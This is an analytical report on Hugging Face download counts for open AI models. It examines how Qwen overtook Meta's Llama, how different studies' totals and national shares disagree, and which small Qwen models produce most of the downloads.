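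The noise also matters less for some questions than for others. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of the features that popular models share, repeated its analysis without the models that had extremely high download counts. The new ranking of which features best predicted downloads had a correlation of 0.97 with the original. This suggests that a few extreme totals, like that of the MIT audio model, had little effect on the study's results. It doesn't rule out an effect from automated traffic spread across thousands of ordinary models, because removing the outliers would leave that traffic in the data.

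Hugging Face's *HF Data for Research* recommends the counts for trends over time and relative comparisons, and calls them less reliable for detailed rankings and absolute comparisons. By that standard, some parts of the January announcement deserve more trust than others. The counts can support a large lead over Llama that lasts for many months. They are poorly suited to identifying the exact month in which Qwen moved ahead, because the counter can lose 8 per cent of a model's downloads in five days. The figure of 700 million has little meaning on its own, because nobody outside Hugging Face and Alibaba can tell how many users it represents.

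Comparisons between model families are most reliable when the errors are similar on both sides. Qwen and Llama are both language models that people load with much the same software, so many of the errors should roughly cancel out. There are two main exceptions. Qwen's small models attract more automated traffic, which makes its lead look too large, and the Hub doesn't record most of Qwen's users in China, which makes the lead look too small. The public counters don't show which effect is bigger.

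## Tracked language models: how Qwen passed Llama

The best public record of Qwen's and Llama's downloads is the series that Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand keep for the ATOM Report. By their count, Qwen passed Llama in late summer 2025 with a lead of about half a per cent, and six months later it had almost twice as many downloads. The exact date Qwen passed Llama depends on choices they made in building the series, but the later lead is too large for those choices to explain.

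### How the series works

Lambert and Brand track only the language models on the Hub that shape what other people build. Their list has about 1,500 models released since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Each takes in text, sometimes with images or other material, and produces text. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can search or compare documents. Their reason is that small specialised models can dominate download counts while having little influence on the technology.

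The list is public and has grown since the newsletter's January 2026 charts. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* later described it as a core of "a few thousand" models and announced a dashboard with daily figures.

Hugging Face gave the analysts historical download data for Meta, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft, covering November 2023 to 10 July 2025. For the period since then, the analysts add the monthly increases in their own daily records to the older figures.

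Lambert and Brand filtered abnormal spikes out of the older data using the interquartile range, the width of the band that contains the middle half of the values. In its usual form, the test flags any day that lies more than a chosen multiple of this range above the band, and they chose 2.5. If a hypothetical model got between 10,000 and 14,000 downloads on the middle half of its days, the range would be 4,000 and the test would flag any day with more than 24,000. They say the filter greatly improved the historical data, which had large unexplained swings. From August 2025 onward, they add the monthly increases unfiltered.

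This combination probably favours Qwen. About two-thirds of Llama's downloads through February 2026 came before September 2025, mostly in the filtered period, while about two-thirds of Qwen's came later. The filter would have removed a burst of automated requests for Llama in 2024, but a similar burst for Qwen in early 2026 would still be counted. The filter may also have removed genuine downloads if many people downloaded a new model in the days after its release. That could have affected any launch before mid-2025, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, but not Qwen3.5, which launched in February 2026.

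The ATOM Report gives two totals for downloads of all tracked models, "over 3 billion" up to March 2026 and 2.04 billion, so the size of the filter's effect is uncertain. The regional figures (1.15 billion for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe) add up to the smaller total, so the family figures presumably come from the same count. If the larger total is from before filtering, the filter removed almost a billion downloads, all from before the crossing.

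The choice of models has a less obvious effect. Leaving out embedding and image models lowers the totals of both Alibaba and Meta, and deciding which language models are prominent enough to track takes judgement. That judgement matters little when comparing Qwen with Llama, since the popular models of both families are easy to identify, but it matters more in comparisons with a developer such as Google, whose output is more mixed.

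### The crossing in August 2025

Lambert and Brand date the crossing to September 2025, when Qwen had 325.4 million downloads and Llama had 323.7 million. But their month labels refer to the first day of the month. "Aug 25", for example, means all downloads up to 31 July 2025. The September figures therefore run to 31 August and the March 2026 figures to 28 February:

| Family | Downloads up to 31 August 2025 | Downloads up to 28 February 2026 | Average per month in between |
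|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 325.4 million | 942.1 million | 102.8 million |
| Llama | 323.7 million | 476.0 million | 25.4 million |

Read this way, the series shows Qwen passing Llama in August 2025. Elsewhere, the ATOM Report says in one place that Chinese models as a group overtook American ones in late July, and in another that they did so in August. Both dates are correct under the same convention, because the August label covers downloads up to the end of July.

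Press reports give a later date, but Xinhua's wording, "by October 2025," is consistent with Qwen passing Llama in August. The phrase may also come from a chart. Qwen led by only 1.7 million downloads at the September label, too little to see on a scale of hundreds of millions, so the two lines would first have looked clearly separate in October. Alternatively, Xinhua's source may have used unfiltered counts or a different list of models.

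A moderate error in the totals would move the date of the crossing by only weeks. In the six months after the crossing, Qwen's total grew by an average of 77 million more downloads a month than Llama's. At that pace, Llama's total at the end of August would have to be about a quarter higher to move the crossing to the start of October. An error that large is possible because it is unclear how much the filter removed, so it is safer to date the crossing to "between August and October 2025" than to either month alone.

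The lead at the end of February 2026, 466 million downloads, is much more secure. Abnormal spikes could account for it only if they had produced three-quarters of Qwen's downloads, and none of Llama's, since Qwen overtook Llama. Qwen also leads on a separate list by Lambert and Brand, which shows the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, using totals from 23 May 2026. The 27 Qwen models on the list total about 1,317 million downloads and the 16 Llama models about 537 million, a ratio of roughly 2.5 to 1. These appear to be lifetime totals taken directly from the Hub, without the filter.

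Another dataset also puts Qwen ahead of Llama. Praas and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters had more than 750 million downloads in 2025, compared with more than 500 million for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Both totals are far higher than the ATOM series would suggest for so few models in a single year.

The ATOM series also provides a rough check on the 700 million downloads that the Qwen team announced in January. Subtracting Qwen's 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 from its cumulative total leaves 788.5 million at the end of January. Lambert and Brand give no figure for January, but Qwen averaged about 94 million downloads a month over the four months since the crossing that lack published figures. Subtracting that average gives about 695 million at the end of 2025. The team's figure therefore fits the public counters well. It may even be low, because the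 series leaves out some Qwen models and filters some older downloads.

### The monthly ranking, with and without Google

Qwen's lead in monthly downloads grew quickly. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen had 87.5 million downloads in December 2025, 1.4 times the combined 61.3 million of Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. In February 2026, Qwen had 153.6 million, 2.2 times the others' 71.2 million. Lambert and Brand caution that the release of Qwen3.5 that month may have exaggerated the gap.

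Google and Microsoft are not among the eight, although both are on the list of leading organizations for which Hugging Face supplied historical data. In January, Interconnects had made a broader claim, that Qwen's December downloads "well outnumber literally every other organization we're tracking combined". This would include Google and Microsoft, but the names and numbers the analysts later published cover only the eight.

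To reverse the result, the missing developers would have needed 26.2 million downloads in December or 82.4 million in February. The regional totals suggest that they had far fewer. American models had 723 million downloads up to the end of February. Llama accounts for 476 million of these, OpenAI for about 79 million, and smaller American developers such as Nvidia and IBM for about 56 million. That leaves roughly 112 million for Google, Microsoft and anyone else since November 2023, an average of 4 million a month. Their monthly downloads were probably above that average recently, but they would have needed almost a quarter of the 112 million in December alone.

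Google has a larger role in Hugging Face's own count for 2026. In the figures that Fortune and The Next Web reported from it, Google had about a fifth as many downloads as Qwen, or 1.8 times as many as Meta. Applying these two ratios to the ATOM figures gives very different estimates for Google, because Meta is much further behind Qwen in Hugging Face's count than Llama is in the ATOM series:

| Assumption about the missing downloads | Rivals in December 2025 (Qwen: 87.5 million) | Rivals in February 2026 (Qwen: 153.6 million) |
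|---|---|---|
| 4 million a month, the long-term average for the remaining American models | 65 million | 75 million |
| Google has a fifth of Qwen's downloads | 79 million | 103 million |
| Google has 1.8 times Llama's average of 25.4 million | 108 million | 118 million |

The last assumption would put the rivals ahead in December. It probably overcounts Google's language model downloads, because Google's Hub total may include other kinds of models. Interconnects also ranked Meta and DeepSeek second and third among the developers it tracked, which is hard to reconcile with Google having nearly twice Llama's downloads. The December claim is probably true for language models even with Google included, but the margin is small. By February, Qwen was ahead under every assumption.

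### Why Llama stalled

Llama's downloads did not fall much in 2025. All the American models in the ATOM series together had 177 million downloads by the end of February 2025, so Llama had at most that many. It must have gained at least 147 million in the next six months, or 24 million a month. In the six months after that, it gained 25 million a month. Llama's pace was therefore flat at best and may have slowed, since the 24 million is a minimum and the 25 million includes unfiltered data. By the same calculation, Qwen gained between 38 and 54 million a month before it passed Llama and 103 million a month afterward.

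Most of Llama's downloads are of old models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024, had 152.4 million downloads by May 2026, still more than any Qwen model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Interconnects found that in late 2025 Llama was by far the most downloaded Western family, even though Meta was no longer updating or supporting it.

Llama 4 did not replace these models. Meta released it in April 2025, the same month Alibaba released Qwen3. Thirteen months later, no Llama 4 model was among the ten most downloaded models in any size class. In each of the three largest classes, fewer than four million downloads would have been enough to make the top ten.

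Part of the problem was that the Llama 4 models were too large to run on an ordinary computer. Both Scout and Maverick are mixture-of-experts models with more than 100 billion parameters, while models with fewer than 10 billion account for about three-quarters of all downloads in the ATOM series. Meta had no newer model of similar size for someone who had built a product on Llama's 8-billion-parameter model in 2024. Qwen3 eventually grew to 66 models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters.

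Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described a "middling reaction" to the Llama family from users and in independent rankings. In their review of 2025, Brand and Lambert put Meta in the last of six tiers of open-model developers, below companies with far fewer downloads. They called Llama's future uncertain because of many reports that Meta would switch to proprietary models.

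After Llama 4, Meta released no major model for a year, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama*. During that year Alibaba updated Qwen3 and then replaced it with Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand link both releases with faster growth in Qwen's adoption.

Llama 4 can explain only part of Qwen's rise. Lambert and Brand trace that rise to Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024, when Llama was near its peak. Qwen was already gaining on Llama then, and Meta's disappointing release of Llama 4 and the long pause that followed meant that nothing slowed Qwen down.

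### Gated access and copies

Meta's access requirements may also reduce Llama's download count. The official Llama repositories are gated, so users must log in, accept Meta's licence and provide contact details before downloading the weights. Qwen models can be downloaded without an account, which gives developers a reason to choose them when automated tests need a small model. This would give Qwen more of the repetitive traffic that inflates small models' totals.

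Gating also gives people a reason to get Llama from someone else's account, where the download doesn't count towards Meta's total. Longpre and colleagues describe a surge in the popularity of organizations that quantize or repackage other developers' models, and call these organizations a new layer between the original developers and users. For example, Unsloth converted a newer Meta model to GGUF and published it as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. Users who follow the instructions on that page download the files from Unsloth's repository.

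Lambert and Brand do not measure how much gating or copies affect Llama's total, and copies of Qwen are common too. At the end of August 2025, counting copies would have kept Llama ahead if Llama copies had 1.7 million more downloads than Qwen copies. Six months later, the difference would have had to be 466 million, almost as many as Llama's entire official total. Gating and copies could therefore have changed when Qwen passed Llama, but they are unlikely to account for Qwen's lead.

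### Meta's open models in late 2026

Meta's first model after the pause, Muse Spark, was not open. Meta introduced it in April 2026 as the start of a new family. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it the company's first AI model without open weights. Ars Technica described it as a clean break from Llama but also reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised that the Muse family would include open models.

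The first of these, Muse Glimmer, came out on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a computer with a single consumer graphics card (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Meta trained it partly on the outputs of Muse Spark, published it on Hugging Face under the same Apache 2.0 licence as Qwen3-0.6B, and compared it with models of similar size from Google and Qwen. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg used the release to call for lower barriers to open models in the United States, so that American companies could compete better with Chinese ones.

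On 15 October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers connected together. The licence has "limited commercial terms", under which many developers, but not all, can use the model for free. *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (Oduah, 2026) reported Meta's claim that the model matched or outperformed similar Chinese models, and named Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM as the leading open-weight models.

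Meta has returned to releasing open-weight models, but under the name Muse rather than Llama. Its developer website lists Llama 4 as the newest Llama model, and it publishes the Muse models on Hugging Face under the account "meta-models". Muse downloads will count in a comparison of Alibaba with Meta, but not in one of Qwen with Llama. They can account for very little of the 227 million downloads that Hugging Face recorded for Meta in 2026, because Muse Glimmer came out only four days before Hugging Face published that figure.

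The new models would need extraordinary success to change the ranking. The most downloaded open model with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1, had 24.8 million downloads by May 2026, sixteen months after its release. At its February pace, Qwen gained that many in less than five days. Muse Glimmer has better prospects because more people can run it, but even the most downloaded model with 10 to 50 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had 68.3 million downloads, which Qwen would gain in about twelve days.

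## Counts of the whole Hub, and why the totals disagree

Several studies count every kind of model on the Hub, including the image generators and embedding models that the ATOM series leaves out. Qwen is far ahead of Google and Meta in the newest of these counts too. But in the same months, one small embedding model had about three-quarters as many downloads as the entire Qwen family.

### Where Qwen stood in late 2026

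Hugging Face published its latest report on the Hub on 30 November 2026. Chinese models hold most of the top places when the Hub's open models are ranked by likes, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), an article about the report from the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网). Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August, got more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the Hub.

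Likes are a poor guide to downloads. *State of Open Models in 2026*, a commentary by the analyst firm theCUBE Research, compared the 25 most liked models with the 25 most downloaded in 2026 and found only one model on both lists. No model published in 2026 was on the download list. New releases attract likes, while downloads accumulate for older models that programs load automatically.

凤凰网 cites small download counts for new Western models, with 2.44 million for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 1.25 million for Meta's Muse Glimmer nearly four months after its release. For Qwen, the article gives likes and derivatives but no new download total. The latest total for the family therefore still comes from Hugging Face's summer report of 14 August, which lists 2,045 million downloads in 2026, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. The Next Web adds that Qwen's total rises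 to 2,061 million if every repository is included.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) gives more recent figures, each for a single month. It uses Model Pulse, a daily record of the Hub's 30-day counters, and credits copies and fine-tunes to the developer of the original model. By this method, Qwen's share of tracked language-model downloads rose from 7 per cent in July 2024 to 29 per cent in September 2025 and 51 per cent in September 2026. In the year to September 2026, Meta's downloads fell by 19 per cent, to 40.8 million, while the total for all developers rose 2.8-fold.

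AI models write The Stochastic Parrot's articles, so its numbers need checking against another source. Its percentages imply about 92 million Qwen downloads in September 2025, and the ATOM series averaged 93 million a month from that September to the following January. The two sources treat copies differently, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the site's figures are roughly the right size.

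### A study of 851,000 models

The most careful count of the whole Hub is *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre and colleagues, with its limit of one download per user, per model, per day. The Hub held 1.88 million models when they did the study. They dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models with 97.6 per cent of all downloads. Their total for June 2020 to August 2025 was 2.2 billion. (The paper's introduction has 1.7 billion, without explaining the difference.)

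Hugging Face's labels often lack details such as a model's size or training data, so trained annotators filled these in for a sample made up of the 200 most downloaded models in each of the 265 weeks. Many models stayed near the top for months, so the sample contains only 2,875 models, which account for 49.6 per cent of downloads.

Hugging Face's spring 2026 report gives the same percentage, but applies it to "the top 200 most downloaded models", or 0.01 per cent of the Hub. This probably confuses the 200 models of each week with 200 models overall. Downloads are very concentrated either way. By the summer, according to theCUBE Research, 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads.

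Because downloads are so concentrated, ignoring the millions of obscure models barely changes a study's totals. Studies disagree because they treat a few thousand popular models differently. They may leave out whole types of model, ignore downloads of old models, or credit a copy to its uploader instead of the original developer.

One disagreement has no obvious explanation. In the summer figures, 85.6 per cent of the Hub's 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more. Longpre and colleagues had found twice as many a year earlier, even though they excluded repeat downloads, which the public counters include. The two analyses must define either a model or a download differently, so comparing their totals directly is risky.

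### China's share, from 6 to 56 per cent

Several of these studies also divide downloads by the country where the model's developer is based, so the shares don't show where the people who download the models live.

Longpre and colleagues found that three American companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had between 40 and 60 per cent of cumulative downloads before late 2022, mostly of models that classify text and images or turn them into embeddings. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, online communities and individual users published large numbers of variants, and the big companies' share fell sharply. Chinese developers became prominent in 2025, mainly through DeepSeek and Qwen.

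China's share of downloads varies widely between counts. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* covered the same research project as the paper, but its table gives China 44.2 per cent of downloads, compared with 17.1 per cent in the paper. Hugging Face's spring report gives China 41 per cent over a year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* dates that year from February 2025 to February 2026 and puts the American share at 36.5 per cent.

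| Count | China | United States | Unaffiliated users | International and online groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, June 2020 to August 2025 | 6.3% | 27.5% | 38.7% | 11.3% |
| Longpre and colleagues, models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 33.8% | 23.8% |
| The Decoder, popular new models | 44.2% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 7.2% |
| Hugging Face, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | Not given | Not given |
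| ATOM series, November 2023 to February 2026 | 56% | 36% | Not a category | Not a category |

The table in The Decoder can't come from the records behind the paper, because it gives China alone 2.7 billion downloads and the paper counts only 2.2 billion for the whole world. It probably comes from the dashboard that Longpre and colleagues put online with the paper. The dashboard uses the public counters, which include every repeat download. Longpre and colleagues expected its results to differ "slightly" from the paper's, but the difference for China is large, perhaps because popular Chinese models get unusually many repeat downloads.

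The totals also depend on who gets credit for copies. In the paper's ranking of recent models, lmstudio-community accounts for more than two-thirds of the downloads credited to international and online groups. A Qwen model downloaded from that account counts toward the international total, not China's. Unaffiliated users also publish many converted copies of Chinese models.

The 41 per cent in the spring report must come from a count that covers fewer downloads or credits them differently. China and the United States together have 77.5 per cent in that count, which leaves 22.5 per cent for everyone else. Yet the same report gives independent developers 39 per cent of all downloads in 2025. Both figures can be right only if the national shares leave out many independent developers' models, or credit those models to the companies whose work the developers adapted. Hugging Face doesn't explain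 which it did.

China leads the United States in every count of recent models, so that part of the claim is well supported. However, the size of the lead depends on the count. It is 1.3 percentage points when each user is counted once a day and about 20 points in the ATOM series. China's share also can't be used as a measure of Qwen's, because DeepSeek accounts for the larger part of it in the user-level data.

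In the longer ranking, which goes back to 2020, Google leads with 6.5 per cent, followed by the group behind Stable Diffusion with 5.4. Qwen isn't in the top ten. It had published models for only two of the five years, and most of its growth came after August 2025.

### The embedding model with 1.55 billion downloads

The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to theCUBE Research. It dates from 2021 and has roughly 23 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of even Qwen3-0.6B. Programs use it to find the passages in a set of documents closest in meaning to a user's question.

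Spread over seven months, 1.55 billion downloads is about 85 every second, which is too many to come from people clicking a download button. Many of the requests presumably come from search programs that load the model when they start. Unlike downloads from software tests, these are part of real use, but their number depends on how often machines restart.

The September data from The Stochastic Parrot support this figure, though it looks extreme enough to be a mistake. That analysis credits downloads to the maker of the original model, so downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a fine-tune of a model by the user nreimers, count toward nreimers. In September nreimers was credited with 258 million downloads. The 1.55 billion works out at 221 million a month, which is reasonably close.

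In the site's ranking, nreimers is first with 258 million downloads, Google second with 199 million and BAAI, a Chinese research institute that publishes embedding models, third with 168 million. This ranking can only cover models that aren't language models, so it doesn't show that Qwen has lost its lead. Meta's 40.8 million downloads were 4.6 per cent of the language-model total, which makes that total about 890 million. Qwen's half of it is about 450 million, which would put Qwen well ahead of nreimers if language models were included.

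The headline that CCPIT carried in August, calling Qwen the "world's most downloaded open AI model", is wrong if it means a single model. The 27 Qwen models on the list that Lambert and Brand compiled in May had 1,317 million lifetime downloads in total, and the embedding model had more than that in seven months.

The claim is probably right about families, but the margin is smaller than it looks. The sentence-transformers account, which publishes all-MiniLM-L6-v2, also has other widely used embedding models. Together, those other models would have needed about 495 million downloads in the same seven months to bring the account level with Qwen.

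Google's total also depends on the method. At 199 million a month, its models other than language models would collect about 1.4 billion downloads in seven months, more than three times the 418 million in the summer report. One likely reason is that BERT, an old but still heavily used Google text model, is on a separate account, google-bert, which a count of Google's main account would miss. Copies and fine-tunes that The Stochastic Parrot credits to Google would widen the gap between the two totals. With the higher total, Qwen would still be ahead of Google, but by much less than five to one.

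Whether the whole-Hub totals count against Qwen depends on the comparison. For a developer choosing between models that write text or code, such as Qwen and Llama, the ATOM series is the better record because it leaves out embedding models like all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which can't do that job. The whole-Hub figures measure more broadly which files programs download most. On that count, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a five-year-old search component, is a serious rival to the entire Qwen family.

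### From 700 million to three billion

Between January and August 2026, published totals for Qwen went from 700 million to three billion. They differ in period, platform and choice of models:

| Total | Date | Source | Platforms | Models and period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 13 January 2026 | Qwen team | Hugging Face | Qwen, all time; choice of repositories not stated |
| 1 billion | 22 January 2026 | KrASIA, citing Hugging Face | Unclear | Qwen, apparently all time |
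| 942.1 million | 28 February 2026 | Lambert and Brand | Hugging Face | Tracked Qwen language models since November 2023, with older spikes removed |
| 2,045 million | 14 August 2026 | Hugging Face, in The Next Web | Hugging Face | Qwen models of all kinds, 2026 only |
| 2,061 million | 14 August 2026 | Hugging Face, in The Next Web | Hugging Face | The same, with every repository |
| More than 3 billion | Mid-August 2026 | Alibaba | All, according to CCPIT | Qwen; all time or six months, depending on the report |

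The ATOM series stood at about 760 million downloads on 22 January, when KrASIA reported one billion. The extra 240 million must come from other platforms, from models the series doesn't track, or from a different rule for counting copies.

Including downloads from other platforms would fit Alibaba's earlier practice. When the company announced 600 million downloads in September 2025, the ATOM series stood at about 400 million, some 200 million fewer. Part of that difference came from the Wan models. A gap of 240 million four months later is about what one would expect if Alibaba had kept counting the same way.

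Qwen's downloads on Hugging Face alone could also reach a billion if copies on other accounts are counted. In the data from The Stochastic Parrot, such copies made up 38 per cent of Qwen's downloads in September 2026. If the share was similar in January, there would have been about 430 million downloads of copies on top of 700 million official downloads. The high figures from Praas and colleagues for the smaller Qwen2.5 models also support this explanation. KrASIA could then be correct in crediting the figure to Hugging Face. However, the billion is more likely a total for all platforms, because that explanation needs no change in Alibaba's usual way of counting.

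The jump to 2,045 million is mostly real growth. It averages 292 million downloads a month, almost twice the 153.6 million that the ATOM series recorded for February, but downloads were rising quickly. The Stochastic Parrot's percentages imply about 280 million downloads of language models from Qwen's own repositories in September, excluding copies. If monthly downloads rose steadily from the February level to the September level, language models would account for about 1.3 billion of the 2,045 million. The other 700 million or so would be embedding models and other kinds that Lambert and Brand don't track, and language models missing from their list. This is a rough estimate, and a few large bursts of automated traffic could change it.

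Alibaba's figure of three billion downloads is harder to interpret because reports of it conflict. Fortune described it as downloads "in the past six months", while CCPIT called it a cumulative total for all platforms. The Hub's own numbers can help decide between these two descriptions.

If the three billion downloads cover six months, about 1.75 billion of them would have been on Hugging Face, at the average pace of 2026. ModelScope and other sites would have supplied the other 1.25 billion, at least six times their apparent contribution up to September 2025. Alibaba's all-time total would also have been around four billion by August, and the company would surely have announced that larger number.

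The cumulative reading fits better. Both the Qwen team and the ATOM series put Qwen's Hugging Face downloads at about 700 million by the start of 2026. Adding the 2,045 million gives about 2,750 million by the end of July, which leaves about 250 million for all other platforms since 2023.

If anything, that difference is too small, because the Hub's count leaves out most of Qwen's users in China. But Alibaba said "more than" three billion, and its total may have been a few weeks old. At the Hub's download rate, a month-old total would omit almost 300 million downloads.

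On this reading, much of the apparent conflict between Alibaba and Hugging Face comes from comparing different periods. The Next Web compared Alibaba's three billion with the Hub's 2,045 million, which leaves out everything before 2026. It concluded that Alibaba's number was about a third larger, but the difference is actually 47 per cent (the Hub's number is about a third smaller than Alibaba's). Once the earlier downloads are included, Alibaba's total exceeds the Hub's by only about 9 per cent, and Alibaba was counting more platforms.

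Some reports treated the two figures as one. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) attributed a figure of three billion downloads in six months to Hugging Face's report and compared it with Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million "in the same period". Readers would conclude that Qwen had seven times as many downloads as Google on the same platform, but Hugging Face had counted about five times as many. At its average pace for the year, Qwen would have passed three billion on Hugging Face alone by the end of August, two weeks after the article came out.

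## Which Qwen models produce the downloads

Most of Qwen's downloads come from a few small models, several of them more than a year old. Alibaba said in August 2026 that it had published more than 460 Qwen models, according to Fortune. In May 2026, the 27 Qwen models on Lambert and Brand's list of top models had 1.317 billion downloads, and five of them accounted for more than half of that. At the Hub's average pace for 2026, all official Qwen repositories together would have had about two billion downloads by then, so the 27 models probably produced well over half of the family's total.

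### The releases behind the lead

| Release | Open sizes | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, September 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 18 trillion training tokens, up from 7 trillion; three sizes that Qwen2 lacked |
| Qwen3, April 2025 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | Optional step-by-step reasoning; 119 languages, up from 29 |
| Qwen3 "2507" updates, July 2025 | 4B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | Separate models for reasoning and for direct answers |
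| Qwen3-VL, autumn 2025 | 2B, 4B, 8B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | Image and video input for the Qwen3 generation |
| Qwen3.5, from February 2026 | 4B, 35B-A3B, 122B-A10B and 397B-A17B, among others | Image input in the main models |
| Qwen4, open models from December 2026 | 35B-A3B | Up to a million tokens of input |

Alibaba brought back the 3B, 14B and 32B sizes in Qwen2.5 because few other developers offered them and they suited users with limited hardware, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Each size came as a base model and as a chat model, which has "Instruct" in its name. Alibaba also published its own quantized versions, and Qwen2.5 soon had more than 100 models.

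Five of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The 3B model has a research licence that rules out commercial use, and the 72B model has Alibaba's own licence. Alibaba released every size of Qwen3 under Apache 2.0.

Qwen3 can answer directly or first write out its reasoning, which takes longer but helps with mathematics and code. In the original release, one model did both. The July updates split the two modes into separate models, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for direct answers.

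The vision-language models, marked "VL", are language models that can also read images. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL uses a vision encoder to turn an image into a grid of numerical features. A small component merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, and a Qwen3 language model processes these tokens together with the text. Documents made up a large part of the training material. Alibaba gathered three million PDFs from the web and four million documents of its own, and used the largest Qwen2.5-VL model to transcribe them.

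The first open Qwen3.5 model was one of the largest, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, gave its size on Hugging Face as 807 gigabytes, about 190 times that of Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct. Smaller versions followed, and in August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters and uses 6 billion at a time. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, described Flash-Next as a preview of the next generation's design.

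Alibaba kept the weights of the first Qwen4 model, Qwen4-Max, private. It released the first open Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December under Apache 2.0, according to 钛媒体's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*. Besides the 35 billion parameters in its name, the model has another 20.5 billion that store information about short sequences of tokens, according to Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*. Alibaba has promised more open Qwen4 models. The download counts for individual models below date from May and include neither Qwen3.8 nor Qwen4.

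### How Alibaba trains its small models

Alibaba pretrained every Qwen3 model, even the smallest, on about 36 trillion tokens, which is 60,000 tokens per parameter for Qwen3-0.6B. It saves resources afterwards through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes two stages of distillation, which Alibaba used for the five smallest dense models and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

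In the first stage, the teacher model answers a set of prompts, with and without written reasoning, and the student model trains on the answers. In the second stage, the student writes its own answers. For each token, the training program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, and adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

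The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student assigns each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher assigns them 0.8 and 0.2. Weighted by the student's probabilities, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program typically scores only the finished answer and the model finds better answers by trial and error. The Qwen team tried both methods on the same partly trained 8-billion-parameter model, using only mathematics and code. The model initially scored 55.0 on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 hours of graphics-processor time, while distillation raised it to 74.4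 in 1,800 hours.

The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, but Alibaba was going to release the teachers anyway. Once they are trained, each additional small chat model takes relatively little compute to finish. A company that publishes only one or two sizes benefits less from a large teacher.

In Alibaba's tests, each Qwen3 base model also performed about as well as a larger Qwen2.5 model. Qwen3-1.7B matched Qwen2.5-3B, for example, and Qwen3-4B matched Qwen2.5-7B. A user could move to a smaller model without losing much quality, though the download counts suggest that many users kept the older one.

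### Downloads by model and size

The table below shows how the Qwen downloads on Lambert and Brand's May 2026 list are split among the list's seven size classes. The percentages are based only on the ten models listed in each class.

| Size class | Most downloaded model | Qwen models in the top ten | Downloads of those Qwen models | Share of the top ten's downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B (108 million) | 4 | 185.9 million | 62% |
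| 1–5B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8 million) | 7 | 681.4 million | 81% |
| 7–9B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152.4 million) | 4 | 291.6 million | 45% |
| 10–50B | gpt-oss-20b (68.3 million) | 4 | 111.0 million | 40% |
| 50–100B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (21.6 million) | 3 | 28.1 million | 32% |
| 100–250B | gpt-oss-120b (37.8 million) | 4 | 15.4 million | 20% |
| Over 250B | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8 million) | 1 | 3.8 million | 3% |

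Qwen has the most downloaded model only in the two smallest classes, and its share declines steadily above 5 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for 88 per cent of the Qwen downloads on the list.

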